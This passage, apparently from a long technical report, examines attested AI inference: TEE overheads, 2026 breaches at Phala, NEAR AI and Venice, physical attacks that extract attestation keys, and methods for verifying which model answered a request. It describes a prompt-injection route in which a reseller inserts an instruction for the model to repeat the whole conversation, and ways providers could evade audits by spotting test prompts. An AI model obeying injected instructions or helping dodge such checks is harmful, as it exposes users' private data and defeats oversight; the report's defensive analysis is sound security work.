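| Intel processors without a GPU | Under 10% in most tests |

The B200 figures come from Asad and Grunseid, and those for older hardware come from *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025). The latter paper found that the H100's performance loss shrank with longer inputs or more simultaneous requests. On Intel processors alone, the delay per token grew by up to 20%, and splitting a model across two processors added 12–24% overhead.

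The differences are large because the GPUs compute at almost full speed, but the system has to encrypt what passes between the chips. Asad and Grunseid found that sending one command to a GPU took about 3.5 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, protection made each step take 2.4 times as long. When they combined the commands into one package, the slowdown fell to 4%. A provider that measures a 35% loss may therefore have a fixable configuration problem.

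Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the time needed to start a protected server and verify its attestation. A phone can hide some of that delay by checking a server while the user is still typing. The figures also cover only a single machine, so a model spread across several machines could lose more performance.

Cohere told Kerner that it charges existing Model Vault customers nothing extra for the protection. Google is also adding it to its own chips. Williams (2026), in *Google launches two new TPUs for long-context AI and hardware-level data security*, reports Google's claim that the protection barely slows a TPU it announced in November.

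### What a valid attestation establishes

InfoQ (2026) described PCC on Google Cloud as offering "cryptographic proof that no operator, including Google, can access inference data". The cryptography proves only which keys signed the reports. The broader claim depends on the assumption that those keys are still secure inside undamaged chips, and researchers have extracted such keys from some processors.

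The attestation also doesn't show whether the software keeps its private key secret or deletes the email. If the measurement leaves out the weights, the attestation doesn't show which model answers either.

If the borrower's phone has made every check in the procedure above, it can accept this sentence:

After this phone sent its challenge, reports were signed with keys that Intel and NVIDIA had certified and were not known to have revoked. The reports state that a TEE had loaded software whose measurement is in the public log, that this software had supplied this public key, and that the GPUs were in protected mode.

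## How attested services have failed

In November 2026, two companies that sell attested inference reported break-ins, and a researcher described how a third could read its customers' answers. None of these cases required breaking a chip. A TEE protects the loan email only if the provider uses it, the software inside has no serious flaws, and the encryption covers everything secret. The measurement must also cover whatever can change the software's behavior, the client's checks must work, and the chip's signing key must stay secret. Since 2025, each of these assumptions has failed in a live service, an audit or a laboratory. A phone that checked carefully would have refused to send the email in some of these cases but detected nothing wrong in others.

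### Protection that was not in use

Phala runs models on attested servers. OpenRouter supplied most of its traffic, about 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, until that traffic stopped on November 11, 2026. Miller connects Phala's breach to the thefts that Dragos had detected with planted secrets, and traces the breach to two weaknesses. The attacker got into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE's protection. The breached server was also running in a developer bypass mode, a test setting that runs the software without the TEE's safeguards. Miller concludes that the TEE should have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly.

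Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar problems to Phala, in which customers' traffic passed through Phala software left in bypass mode.

A client is more likely to catch this failure than any other described here. A server without TEE protection should not be able to produce a valid report that ties its key to an accepted measurement, so a phone that required such a report would not have sent the loan email. If the phone did accept the server, the list of approved software must have included a version meant for testing.

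If the email went through the budgeting app and OpenRouter, the borrower's phone would never receive an attestation, so an attested provider's name on the route would not be evidence about the server that handled her request. An auditor can check for this problem by requesting attestations from every production server at unannounced times, since a server set up for a demonstration may differ from the rest.

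### Flawed software inside the TEE

NEAR AI also runs models in TEEs, using SGLang, an open-source program that loads a model and passes it requests. Between November 6 and 8, 2026, an attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang to run their own code on one of the company's servers. NEAR AI (2026) disclosed on November 9 that the attacker could have observed requests while the server was processing them, including those in confidential mode.

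The attacker used that server to reach other systems and download the names, email addresses and some billing details of about 100 users. They also took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents. The Hacker News put the theft from the agents in its headline, *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026), but those agents were on an older system that had never used a TEE. The possible exposure of confidential requests is more relevant to attested inference, because those requests were readable even though the TEE was in use.

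NEAR AI explained that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host but not from a vulnerability in the software inside.

NEAR AI's report attributes the break-in to SGLang, but Miller found that the company's choices also contributed. SGLang has an administrative function for updating a model's weights that can run incoming data as code, so it is supposed to require a password. NEAR AI never set one. A bug in its proxy, the program that receives outside requests, then let the attacker reach an administrative function. Another provider using SGLang with a password and a proxy without this bug might have avoided the break-in.

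The phone could not have detected any of this. NEAR AI's servers were running the software that the company had published, and the flaw was already in that software when the hardware measured it, so the measurement matched and the attestation was correct.

Someone reading the code had a better chance of finding the problem. Teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI's service, had reviewed every software image that NEAR AI had released since July. In August it noted that SGLang's control functions required no password, and in September that only the proxy kept outside requests from reaching them. It missed the function that could run code and the bug in the proxy. An auditor who finds an unprotected function therefore has reason to report it as a serious problem even before finding a way to reach it.

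Even after the provider fixes such a flaw, a dishonest host can run the old version and exploit it if phones still accept that version's measurement. The attestation will still be valid. To prevent this, the provider has to withdraw the old measurement, and phones have to receive notice of the withdrawal before they send anything. Apple's design for PCC on Google Cloud also limits how long an intruder can stay by recycling the shared inference software after a short time.

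### An answer key that the reseller could replace

Venice resells attested inference built on NEAR AI's and Phala's software, and advertises end-to-end encryption. The phone encrypts its question so that only the TEE can read it. The phone also sends a key for the TEE to encrypt the answer with, but the format Venice uses leaves this key outside the encrypted part of the request. Venice's server rewrites the unencrypted part of every request. Miller says that an insider at Venice, or anyone who broke into its servers, could therefore substitute their own key and read the answers.

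The flaw could expose the question too. KTibow, the researcher who reported it, wrote on X that Venice or Phala could insert an instruction telling the model to repeat the entire conversation. The model's answer would then contain the loan email, encrypted to the intruder's key. Miller does not report that anyone has done this.

Every attestation check could succeed during such an attack. The TEE is real, its software is on the list, and the phone has encrypted the question to the right key. The intruder can re-encrypt the answer with the borrower's key, so her phone decrypts it normally. Oblivious HTTP avoids this problem because it never sends the key for the answer unencrypted.

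Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March had missed the flaw. One was Miller's own, and Juraj Bednar, who founded a hackerspace in Slovakia, wrote two others. If each review had an independent 50% chance of finding the flaw, all four would miss it only about 6% of the time. But reviewers who read the same files with the same questions in mind tend to overlook the same things, so four clean reviews may provide little more assurance than one.

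Miller adds that this kind of software has had almost no professional scrutiny. The security company zkSecurity audited dstack, which NEAR AI's and Phala's services run on, in 2025. He knows of no other professional audit, and of no bug bounty covering this software at any of the attested inference providers he follows. An auditor checking for the Venice problem can list every request field sent outside the encryption and ask what would happen if the reseller changed it.

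### Settings that the measurement left out

A measurement covers only the files that someone chose to measure. Programs also read settings when they start, and a setting can change a program's behavior as much as a code change can.

Trail of Bits, a security company, found such a gap when it audited Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. The TEE accepted *environment variables*, settings that the surrounding system passes to a program at startup, without including them in the measurement. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) explains that a malicious insider at Meta could have used one of these variables to load hostile code. That code could have copied every message to a secret server while the attestation remained valid.

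Meta now allows only letters, numbers and a few harmless symbols in these variables, and its software checks for variables known to be dangerous. Trail of Bits concludes that, in general, a TEE must either measure everything it loads or treat it as potentially hostile. Meta's fix does the second. This lets the company change ordinary settings without publishing a new measurement each time, but it relies on the filter catching everything that could do harm.

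The WhatsApp user's phone could not have detected the gap, because the measurement matched the expected value. An auditor could find it by listing every input the software reads at startup and checking whether changing each one changes the measurement.

In June 2026 an attacker used startup instructions against Phala's customers, this time through a bug in the system they use to manage their machines. The attacker replaced the script that runs before the main program on other people's protected machines. According to Phala, the new script copied the machines' secrets to a server the attacker controlled. Saving the change restarted each machine, so the script ran at once.

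Phala reported that the TEEs and the attestation chain were unaffected, which is accurate about the chips, but customers still lost their secrets. Only machines that used one of Phala's two key-management services were exposed. The other service records its rules on a blockchain, so the attacker probably could not have approved a changed script alone. A customer watching closely could have noticed an unexpected restart. A client could have detected more if the measurement covered the script and the client rejected unfamiliar values.

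Even a complete measurement is hard to interpret without a reproducible build. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay on an Ethereum research forum, reports that outsiders could not reproduce the firmware that starts protected virtual machines on Google Cloud. Google builds its own version with proprietary tools.

### Errors in the checking code

The code that checks attestations can also be wrong. On Intel's processors, a small program called the *quoting enclave* signs the reports, and the checking code has to confirm that the right program signed them. Phala's *dstack security update attestation pipeline hardening* (2026) disclosed that one of its software libraries had not required this check. An application that relied on the library could have accepted a report from an unauthorized signer.

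A researcher reported this and other problems in January, and Phala published the fixes in February. The update also enforced stricter rules about out-of-date firmware and stopped clients from choosing the server that supplies Intel's data on keys and firmware. If an attacker can choose that server, the checker may receive old data in which a stolen key still appears valid.

Besides the timing leak in the relay, the NCC Group's 2025 review of Google's Private AI Compute found three problems in the attestation mechanism that could have interrupted the service or allowed attacks on the protocol. Google said it was working on fixes. The reviewers judged that Google had greatly limited the risk of exposing users' data, unless Google as an organization decided to expose it. That exception exists because, in the original design, Google itself checked most of the servers against a private list.

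These errors are hard to notice in normal use because a faulty checker still accepts genuine reports. To find them, an auditor has to submit bad reports, much as Dittmar and colleagues did with PCC's tokens. The checker should reject, for example, a report with the wrong signer, one with old firmware and one made for a different key.

### Physical attacks on server memory

Unlike the failures described above, the attacks reported in three groups of findings in autumn 2025 defeated the chips themselves. The findings showed that someone with physical access to a server could do this by fitting a device called an *interposer* between the processor and its memory.

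The attacks exploit a shortcut in the way server chips encrypt memory. Early TEEs protected no more than 256 megabytes, little enough to use a method that produces a different result each time, even for the same data. Today's servers may have to protect thousands of times as much without slowing down. Their chips therefore use *deterministic* encryption, in which the same data at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted result:

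encrypted value = E(*key*, *address*, *data*)

An observer who can't decrypt a value can still see when it repeats, and may gradually work out what it is. Signing is especially vulnerable because each signature uses a secret number, and anyone who learns that number for a single signature can calculate the signing key.

| Attack | Access needed | Equipment cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | An interposer on DDR4, an older type of server memory | About $50 | Read and altered protected memory on Intel chips; made a tampered virtual machine pass attestation on AMD chips |
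| WireTap | An interposer on DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Extracted an attestation key from Intel's SGX, its older TEE design |
| TEE.fail | An interposer on DDR5, the current type, and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Extracted attestation keys from Intel chips, broke AMD's protections and impersonated NVIDIA's protected GPUs |

The costs are the researchers' own figures and cover equipment, not the expertise needed to build and use it. Hacken's *SGX WireTap and Battering RAM* also describes the two earlier attacks as simple and cheap, and stresses that they don't depend on software bugs. So a software update can't simply remove the cause.

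TEE.fail requires control of the operating system, which a dishonest cloud host already has. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes an attack that takes about three minutes.

Phala responded to WireTap by replacing SGX with TDX, Intel's newer design, together with NVIDIA's protected GPUs. About a month after WireTap, TEE.fail defeated both TDX and the GPU protections. Phala and Oasis, a rival blockchain company, disagree about the harm that the earlier attacks did, and both had a commercial reason for their accounts. Phala said its architecture had kept it unaffected, while Oasis listed Phala among several networks that had to make emergency upgrades.

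Intel and AMD responded to these findings by saying that physical attacks are outside the threat model for their memory encryption. Schneier rejects this, arguing that secure enclaves are meant precisely to protect against physical access.

The reply is reasonable for a bank that rents machines from a large cloud company and mainly fears other customers and remote hackers. It is much weaker as a defense of the promise in the loan example, that the host itself can't read the borrower's email, because the host owns the building and employs the people who open the servers. It is weaker still when a small company or a private seller keeps the machine on its own premises.

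### What a forged attestation makes possible

An attacker who fits an interposer to one server could expose the prompts on that server. Extracting the server's attestation key is worse, because the attacker can use the key on other machines. The news article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* reports that even processors from other chip makers could then falsely attest that Intel's hardware protects them.

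Suppose an attacker buys a server, extracts its key at home and uses the key to pass off an ordinary computer as an attested server. A reputable data center's physical security doesn't prevent this, because the attacker never has to enter the building. If the attacker can direct traffic to the fake server, the borrower's phone will check a signature that traces back to Intel and a report that contains the phone's challenge, the attacker's public key and a measurement copied from the public log. These checks pass, so the phone encrypts the email to the attacker's key.

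The stolen key works for every phone that accepts it until someone discovers the theft, Intel revokes the key, and the phones receive the revocation. The attacker can also replace the model or change its answers, so the borrower might receive advice that the lender wrote.

Forgery also weakens the attestations that auditors may save as evidence of what software ran on a given day. If someone had stolen a signing key by then, a saved attestation shows only that a holder of the key signed it. A public log with reliable dates limits the damage, because an attacker can't easily add a forged report to last year's entries.

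A careful auditor might still detect a copied key, because the certificate behind an Intel attestation key belongs to a particular processor. If the same processor appeared in two cities, or handled more requests than one machine could, that would suggest a copy. Each phone receives an attestation from only one server, so someone has to collect attestations from many users, without recording who they are, to find these signs.

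An attacker could use NVIDIA's reports to mislead a phone without stealing a key from NVIDIA. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a GPU's report was not tied to the virtual machine that used the GPU. The TEE.fail researchers could therefore present a valid report from one GPU as evidence about another. Both reports had real signatures, but they did not describe the same protected system.

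### Location checks and additional signatures

After TEE.fail, Phala (2025) told its customers they were safe because the attack required direct access to a running server. It also conceded that attestation alone doesn't prove where a workload runs. A data center's physical security gives users no assurance if their phones can't verify that the workload is running there.

Two lines of work try to supply that information. *Data center execution assurance* ties an attestation to evidence that a particular operator runs the machine. *Proof of Cloud* relies on witnesses who vouch that a particular protected machine belongs to a cloud operator, even when the operator provides no such evidence. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* found that Google Cloud lacked such evidence, because its attestations for virtual machines on Intel and AMD chips carried no real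 endorsement from Google. Apple's record of the hardware in PCC's Google Cloud fleet serves a similar purpose.

With a location check, an attacker has to extract a key from a machine inside an approved building. This rules out someone who has only bought a server, but not the building's operator or an employee with access to the racks. The borrower also has to trust the witnesses, or whoever keeps the hardware record.

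Requiring signatures from several vendors addresses a different weakness, reliance on a single signing key. If an attacker had a 1% chance of obtaining each of two keys, and the two events were independent, the chance of obtaining both would be 0.01%. But they may not be independent, because someone who can open a server has access to every chip on the board. An attacker may not even need the second vendor's key, as the borrowed GPU report showed. The signatures add much more protection if they all cover the same machine and encryption key.

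The choice of vendors also matters. On a Google Cloud server, a signature from Google's Titan chip could stop someone who had stolen only an Intel key, but it would add little protection against Google, which makes the chip and controls the building.

### Whether the TEEs failed

Miller describes the NEAR AI incident as an exploit of vulnerable software in which the TEE worked as intended. Phala's and NEAR AI's accounts of their incidents support him about the chips, since neither shows attackers breaking the memory encryption or forging an attestation. The attackers used an exposed dashboard, a bypass mode, a missing password and a faulty proxy. A provider without TEEs can make the same mistakes, and even if it makes none, its staff and cloud host can read the prompts.

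Services promised users privacy, and working chips alone can't guarantee it. *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, starts from encrypted messaging, where mathematics backs the guarantee that only the participants can read a conversation. A bug in the messaging company's servers can't reveal a message that those servers never had the key to read. With attested inference, the loan email must be readable on someone else's machine, so a bug in any program that handles it there can expose it.

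The public cases don't show how often chips fail. The theft of a prompt may be discovered, as it was with Dragos's planted secrets, but a forged attestation looks valid to the person it deceives, so the lack of any known physical attack on an inference service is weak evidence that none has happened. Software failures among attested providers may look more common than they are, because these companies publish code that outsiders can search for mistakes. A conventional provider with the same missing password might never have had to explain it.

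Both readings are partly right. The TEEs appear to have resisted hostile software outside the protected area, the threat they were built for, wherever a provider switched them on. But "used properly" covers much ordinary engineering that an attestation doesn't test. A borrower whose phone made every check could have counted on catching only one of the failures in live services, Phala's bypass mode. She depended on people who read the code to catch the others, and at the companies Miller examined, most of those people were volunteers.

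## Checking which model produced the answer

A service can keep the loan email private and still answer it with a different model from the one it advertises. Suppose the company running the budgeting app promises a large model that independent testers found careful about debt, but uses a smaller one. The borrower still gets a fluent answer and has no obvious reason to doubt it.

### Why the named model may not have answered

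Providers that substitute a model for the one they advertise usually do so to save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a provider can run a smaller model or *quantize* the advertised one, which means storing its weights as less precise numbers.

A provider running the right weights can still change the answer with a hidden *system prompt* (standing instructions to the model), as the experiment with payday lenders showed.

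Some services offer a router that picks a model for each request. If the app's developer chose that option, the service can switch models without breaking a promise, but the borrower can't rely on test results for any one model.

Mistakes can have the same effect as cheating. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. The bug kept the model from choosing the most likely tokens, so some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. The paper also cites tests of Kimi K2, a model with downloadable weights, in which some companies' versions were only 61–72% similar to the reference version in how they called tools.

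### Attesting the weights as well as the software

Serving software can load many different models, so an attestation that covers only the software doesn't identify the one that answered.

Cai and colleagues describe how to include the weights. The provider computes a hash of the disk that holds them and writes it into the server's startup settings, which the hardware measures. A small startup program, also measured, then checks the disk against that hash. In simplified form:

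*W* = H(*weights*)

measurement = H(*startup program* ‖ *settings containing W*)

If the host swaps the weights, the check fails. If it also changes *W* to match, the measurement changes and the phone should refuse to send the email. Quantizing the model changes *W* too, so a provider can't pass off a compressed copy as the original.

Someone must still establish which *W* belongs to which model. If the weights are downloadable, anyone can compute their hash and compare it with *W*. An auditor should also check whether the software can replace the weights after startup. SGLang, the program involved in NEAR AI's breach, has a function that does this, and a hash checked only at startup wouldn't reveal the change.

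A provider whose graphics processors have no protected mode can use a TEE to check their work. Most of that work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, or matrices. If the GPU reports that *A* times *B* equals *C*, the TEE picks a random list of numbers, *r*, and tests whether

*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

This check takes far less work than repeating the multiplication, and a wrong *C* will very probably fail it. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones. With 6,000-token prompts, the paper's system produced the first token 2.6 to 3.4 times as fast as an earlier design. The newer system doesn't try to hide the prompt, so a service could use it to show that the right model answered while the host read the borrower's email.

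### When an attested proxy forwards the request

Suppose the budgeting app's developer wants a closed model, whose owner keeps the weights secret. Some attested services don't run such models themselves but forward requests to the companies that do. OpenGradient's *Private LLM Inference* describes a system in which the phone encrypts its request to a TEE, which decrypts it and sends the readable text to a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. When the answer comes back, the TEE signs this value:

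H(*request hash* ‖ *output hash* ‖ *time*)

The signature lets the phone confirm that approved software handled this request and returned this output. The request includes the name of the chosen model, so the signature also shows which model the TEE requested, but not which model the other company ran. If that company used a smaller model or added its own instructions, every check on the phone would still pass. The privacy protection doesn't extend to that company either, since it receives the readable email.

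The proxy can still prevent a reseller from taking OpenAI's place if its approved code contacts only OpenAI's servers and checks their certificate. The borrower then has to trust OpenAI about which model it ran, but not a chain of unfamiliar companies.

### Comparing answers with a reference copy

Without attestation, a user has to infer which model is running from its answers. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. In tests by Cai and colleagues, models could give their family name and developer, but they gave reliable answers to less than 5% of questions about details such as their size or quantization. A system prompt telling the model to claim another identity usually worked.

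A better method is to compare many answers with those from a copy known to be genuine. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed an early test of this kind. The auditor sends each of 20 to 25 prompts to the service about ten times and does the same with the reference copy. For each pair of answers to a prompt, the auditor counts the positions where both have the same token. Averaging these counts gives a measure of similarity, and the test then computes

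difference = similarity within the service's answers + similarity within the copy's answers − 2 × similarity between the two sets

If the same model produced both sets with the same settings, the difference should be close to zero. In simulations, the test had a median *power* (the chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4% against changes such as quantization. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models for less than $1 each. The test flagged 11, and some differed from Meta's weights more than a different model would have.

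A dishonest provider can evade this test by substituting another model for only some of the answers. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of a model's answers with those of a quantized copy, the test's detection rate fell to about 5%, which is how often it would flag an honest service by chance. They also warn that differences in software can make an honest provider look dishonest.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service, so the service never receives a repeated prompt that might reveal the audit. The auditor compares each answer with about 100 answers to the same prompt from the reference copy.

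#### Allowing for honest differences

Honest providers run the same model with different settings, often without documenting them. *CertClaim* (2026) points out that a test based on a single reference setup can wrongly flag such a difference as a model substitution.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, tried to separate the two. Their method scores each answer by how improbable it is under the claimed model:

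*z* = (actual improbability − expected improbability) / standard deviation

The auditor then adjusts the assumed *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, until the batch's scores center on zero. An honest change of settings tends to shift all the scores together, so this adjustment removes most of its effect. A substitute model still leaves individual answers with very high scores. The auditor counts the scores above 3 and compares the count with that of honest setups.

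Mei and colleagues tested the method on 26 ordinary endpoints running two open models. An audit used 200 requests and cost under $0.16 in API charges. It wrongly flagged each honest endpoint at most 6.9% of the time. To measure power, they replaced some of the answers with those of other models. These results are for Qwen3.8-27B, with longer answers and each provider's default settings:

| Model substituted | Power when it answers 5% of requests | 10% | 25% |
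|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, through a third-party provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, through its developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows are for the previous release of the same model, and the result depended heavily on who ran it. A provider that never upgraded could therefore pass the audit. Endpoints running heavily compressed versions of the model also passed when the answers were short.

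A failed audit doesn't identify the cause either. One endpoint whose documentation says it adds a system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones, although it may have been running the right model. *AgentProv* (2026) proposes auditing a model's choice of tools instead of its wording, because system prompts can make honest providers fail text-based tests. This method detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models tested. *CertClaim* objects that a system prompt can also change which tools a model chooses.

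### Resellers that misstate their models

An auditor can check a reseller of a closed model by comparing it with the developer's own service, since the model can't be downloaded as a reference. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that don't document where they send requests. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers. They couldn't verify the identity of the individuals running 15 of them.

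The researchers tested 24 endpoints from three popular resellers. They sent each one questions designed to bring out differences between models, then compared the answers with a database of known models. In 11 cases, the closest match was not the model the reseller named. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Another three endpoints matched the right model but differed substantially from the official version.

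On six test endpoints that the researchers set up, this method wrongly flagged an honest endpoint 3% of the time and missed a substitution 5% of the time. The corresponding error rates for Gao and colleagues' test were 4.67% and 18.67%. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat a match as evidence of a model's identity, not proof. The reseller could also switch models after the test.

The largest drop in accuracy occurred where the model's identity seemed right. On a set of US medical licensing questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google but about 37% through each reseller. All three endpoints had matched Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of them loosely. The study couldn't determine whether the identification was wrong or something else had made the answers worse. Either way, a matching identity would not have assured someone asking about a loan or an illness that the answers were as accurate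 as Google's.

### Repeating the computation

An auditor who has the weights can rerun a request and compare the results in detail. The results can differ even when the same model produced both, because computers round numbers after each step and the order of the steps affects the rounding. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.

A GPU may add numbers in a different order depending on its design and on how many requests it is processing, which can slightly change the result. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that small change can affect which one the model outputs, and the rest of the answer may then diverge. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers, even though the model always output its most likely token.

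This variation isn't necessarily random. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reproduced results exactly, given the hardware, the software versions, how the provider divided the work among chips, and how many requests it processed together. That last number changes constantly, so the provider would have to record it.

TOPLOC tolerates the variation. While generating the answer, the provider makes a 258-byte record every 32 tokens. Each record contains the 128 largest values from the model's last layer, because rounding affects large values least. The auditor later runs the whole text through the same model in a single pass, which is much faster than generating it token by token, and checks that the values are close enough to those recorded. In Ong and colleagues' experiments, this detected every change of model, prompt or precision without a false alarm.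 But Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's fixed threshold fails to detect small changes such as quantization.

They also note that the record doesn't prove that the claimed model wrote the text. A provider could generate the answer with a cheap model, then run the claimed model over it once to produce a valid record. This would reduce the savings but not necessarily eliminate them.

DiFR addresses this problem by checking the choice of each token. Models usually pick tokens partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a *seed*. In a common method, the model gives each possible token a score, and the software chooses the token with the highest value of

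score + temperature × random number

If the auditor knows the seed, it can use the same random numbers as the provider, so if both run the same model, only rounding differences can change the result. In the experiments, over 98% of tokens matched. When one didn't, the auditor measured how far the provider's token fell short of the expected one. With 300 tokens of output, this almost perfectly distinguished a model with 4-bit weights from the original. Subtler changes took several thousand tokens to detect, and on one model, the auditor couldn't detect the smallest changes when allowing for different types of GPU.

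An auditor can use DiFR on ordinary requests only if the provider accepts a chosen seed and discloses how it samples tokens. At temperature zero there is no randomness, so anyone with the weights can check a provider without its help. But a dishonest provider could use the real model only for requests at temperature zero.

These methods also conflict with privacy, because the auditor needs the prompt to rerun a request. An outside auditor can either read the borrower's email or test the service with invented prompts. The borrower could check her own answers, but she would need a computer that can run the model.

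### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof lets someone check which model produced an answer without rerunning the model or trusting a chip manufacturer. The provider publishes a *commitment*, a short value that, like a hash, is tied to one specific set of weights. It then sends each answer with a proof that those weights produced it from the user's prompt.

The main obstacle has been computing time. Karvonen and colleagues report that zkLLM, a 2024 system, spent 986 seconds on the commitment and then 803 seconds proving a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. A model makes one such pass for each token it generates.

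Two systems from 2026 are far faster. Solberg built one, and Anthropic built the other, FlashProve. The figures below come from Solberg's paper, *Sable* (2026).

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick, with about 400 billion parameters |
| Speed on one GPU | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | About 111 tokens per second, in batches of 1,024-token texts |
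| Size of proof | 134.8 MiB | About 18.8 MB |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |
| What the proof covers | The whole answer, including random sampling | One token by default; an option covers every token, but less strictly |

Sable's proof costs about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request and takes 41 to 50 times as long to produce as the answer. A provider that proved one request in a hundred would therefore need roughly 40–50% more computing time. Proving every request would be far too expensive for most services. Checking a proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core, which is manageable for an auditor but slow for a phone.

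Both systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with exact whole-number calculations, which avoids rounding differences but slightly changes the model. Sable's version had the same most likely token as the original 86.3% of the time. The provider has to use this version for its customers, because the proof doesn't cover the original.

Sable suits models with public weights. Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 Sable proofs. FlashProve hides the weights but limits how many batches of proofs can use one commitment. *FlashProve-Next* removes that limit but requires storing about 32 bytes per parameter, or nearly 13 terabytes for a model the size of Llama 4 Maverick.

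Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that proofs also leave out the tools a model uses, because they cover only the model's own computation. If the model searches the web for the lender's license, the provider could invent the search result and still supply a valid proof of the answer.

### How many requests to check

Rerunning or proving only some requests saves money, but it may miss a provider that rarely cheats. If a provider uses a substitute for a fraction *q* of requests, the chance that *n* random checks all miss it has the same form as for planted secrets:

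(1 − *q*)^*n*

If the provider substitutes another model on 1% of requests (*q* = 1%) and the auditor checks 300 requests (*n* = 300), the chance of missing every substitution is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If the provider substitutes on one request in a thousand, the auditor needs about 3,000 checks to bring that chance down to 5%.

The formula assumes that each check correctly judges a single request. If a check detects a substitute only half the time, the effective *q* halves, and 300 checks miss every substitution 22% of the time. Mei and colleagues' statistical test evaluates answers as a group instead of judging each request. In the experiments, it raised an alarm only when more than five to eight of 200 answers looked abnormal, depending on the model and settings. At *q* = 1%, only two of the 200 answers would come from the substitute on average.

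The provider must also be unable to tell checks from ordinary requests. If it can recognize 90% of them and uses the real model for those, the effective *q* falls from 1% to 0.1%, and 300 checks have a 74% chance of finding nothing. If it recognizes all of them, no number of checks will detect the substitution. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could identify well-known test questions or repeated prompts and send only those to the genuine model. An auditor's account or network address could also identify the checks.

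Choosing what to check is safer after the provider has answered. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training project that used TOPLOC this way. The companies generating text had to supply a record with every batch and didn't know which batches would be checked, so cheating on any of them was risky. For a commercial service, a relay and blind-signed tokens would help hide which requests come from the auditor, provided the prompts look ordinary. They would also make it harder for a provider to give a particular customer a worse model.

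Even then, an audit gives the borrower only a probability about the service as a whole. If 300 random checks find nothing, her loan question could still have been among the few sent to a cheaper model. Attesting the weights avoids this uncertainty because her phone can check the server before every request.

### Confirming the identity of a closed model

If a model's weights are downloadable, a confirmed hash identifies a file that anyone can study. With a closed model, outsiders have only a hash and the company's name for the model, which Cai and colleagues describe as an alias for particular weights. A phone can confirm that the hash hasn't changed, but it can't determine whether the weights match the company's description, how the company trained them, or whether they contain a hidden trigger.

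An unchanged hash is still useful because it links an answer to earlier tests of the model. If an auditor tests a closed model's advice on loans in September and records its hash, a borrower who sees the same hash in December knows that her answer came from the tested weights. If the company quietly replaced the model with a cheaper one, the hash would change, and a public log would show when. If the September test found that the model recommended ruinous loans, the matching hash would give her good reason to ignore its advice.

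## Why a verified model can still mislead or harm its user

A phone can confirm exactly which model answered the borrower's question, but that model can still give her bad advice. An attestation covers one run of a program, so it can't establish that the program would behave well across all the requests people may send it.

### One run and every possible request

Let *P* be the whole attested program, including the model's weights, let *x* be the borrower's request, and let *y* be the answer. If the hardware is sound and the measurement covers all of *P*, the attestation establishes that

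H(*P*) = *M* and *y* = *P*(*x*)

where *M* is the measurement the phone accepts. A claim that the model behaves well has a different form:

for every request *x* that users may send, *P*(*x*) is acceptable

The attestation is valid whatever the output *y* is, so a program that answered "accept the loan" to every question would pass. The claim about behavior also needs a standard for what is acceptable, on which a lender and a debt counselor may disagree. It covers an enormous number of requests, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens.

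The hash identifies *P* without evaluating it. A model that recommends ruinous loans has a hash that looks as random as any other.

Inspecting *P* directly is harder for a model than for ordinary software. An auditor can read the code that deletes the loan email and work out when it runs. A model's weights are billions of numbers, and no one has a method for deducing from them how the model will advise every borrower.

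Fixing the model can help other people study it, especially if the company publishes the weights, because researchers can then examine the model's internal workings and run as many tests as their resources allow. But a fixed model isn't always available for study. PCC had no public interface for outside tests, so Dittmar and colleagues had to disable protections on their own Macs to send it custom questions. The benefit also depends on what studying a model can reveal.

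### What random tests can rule out

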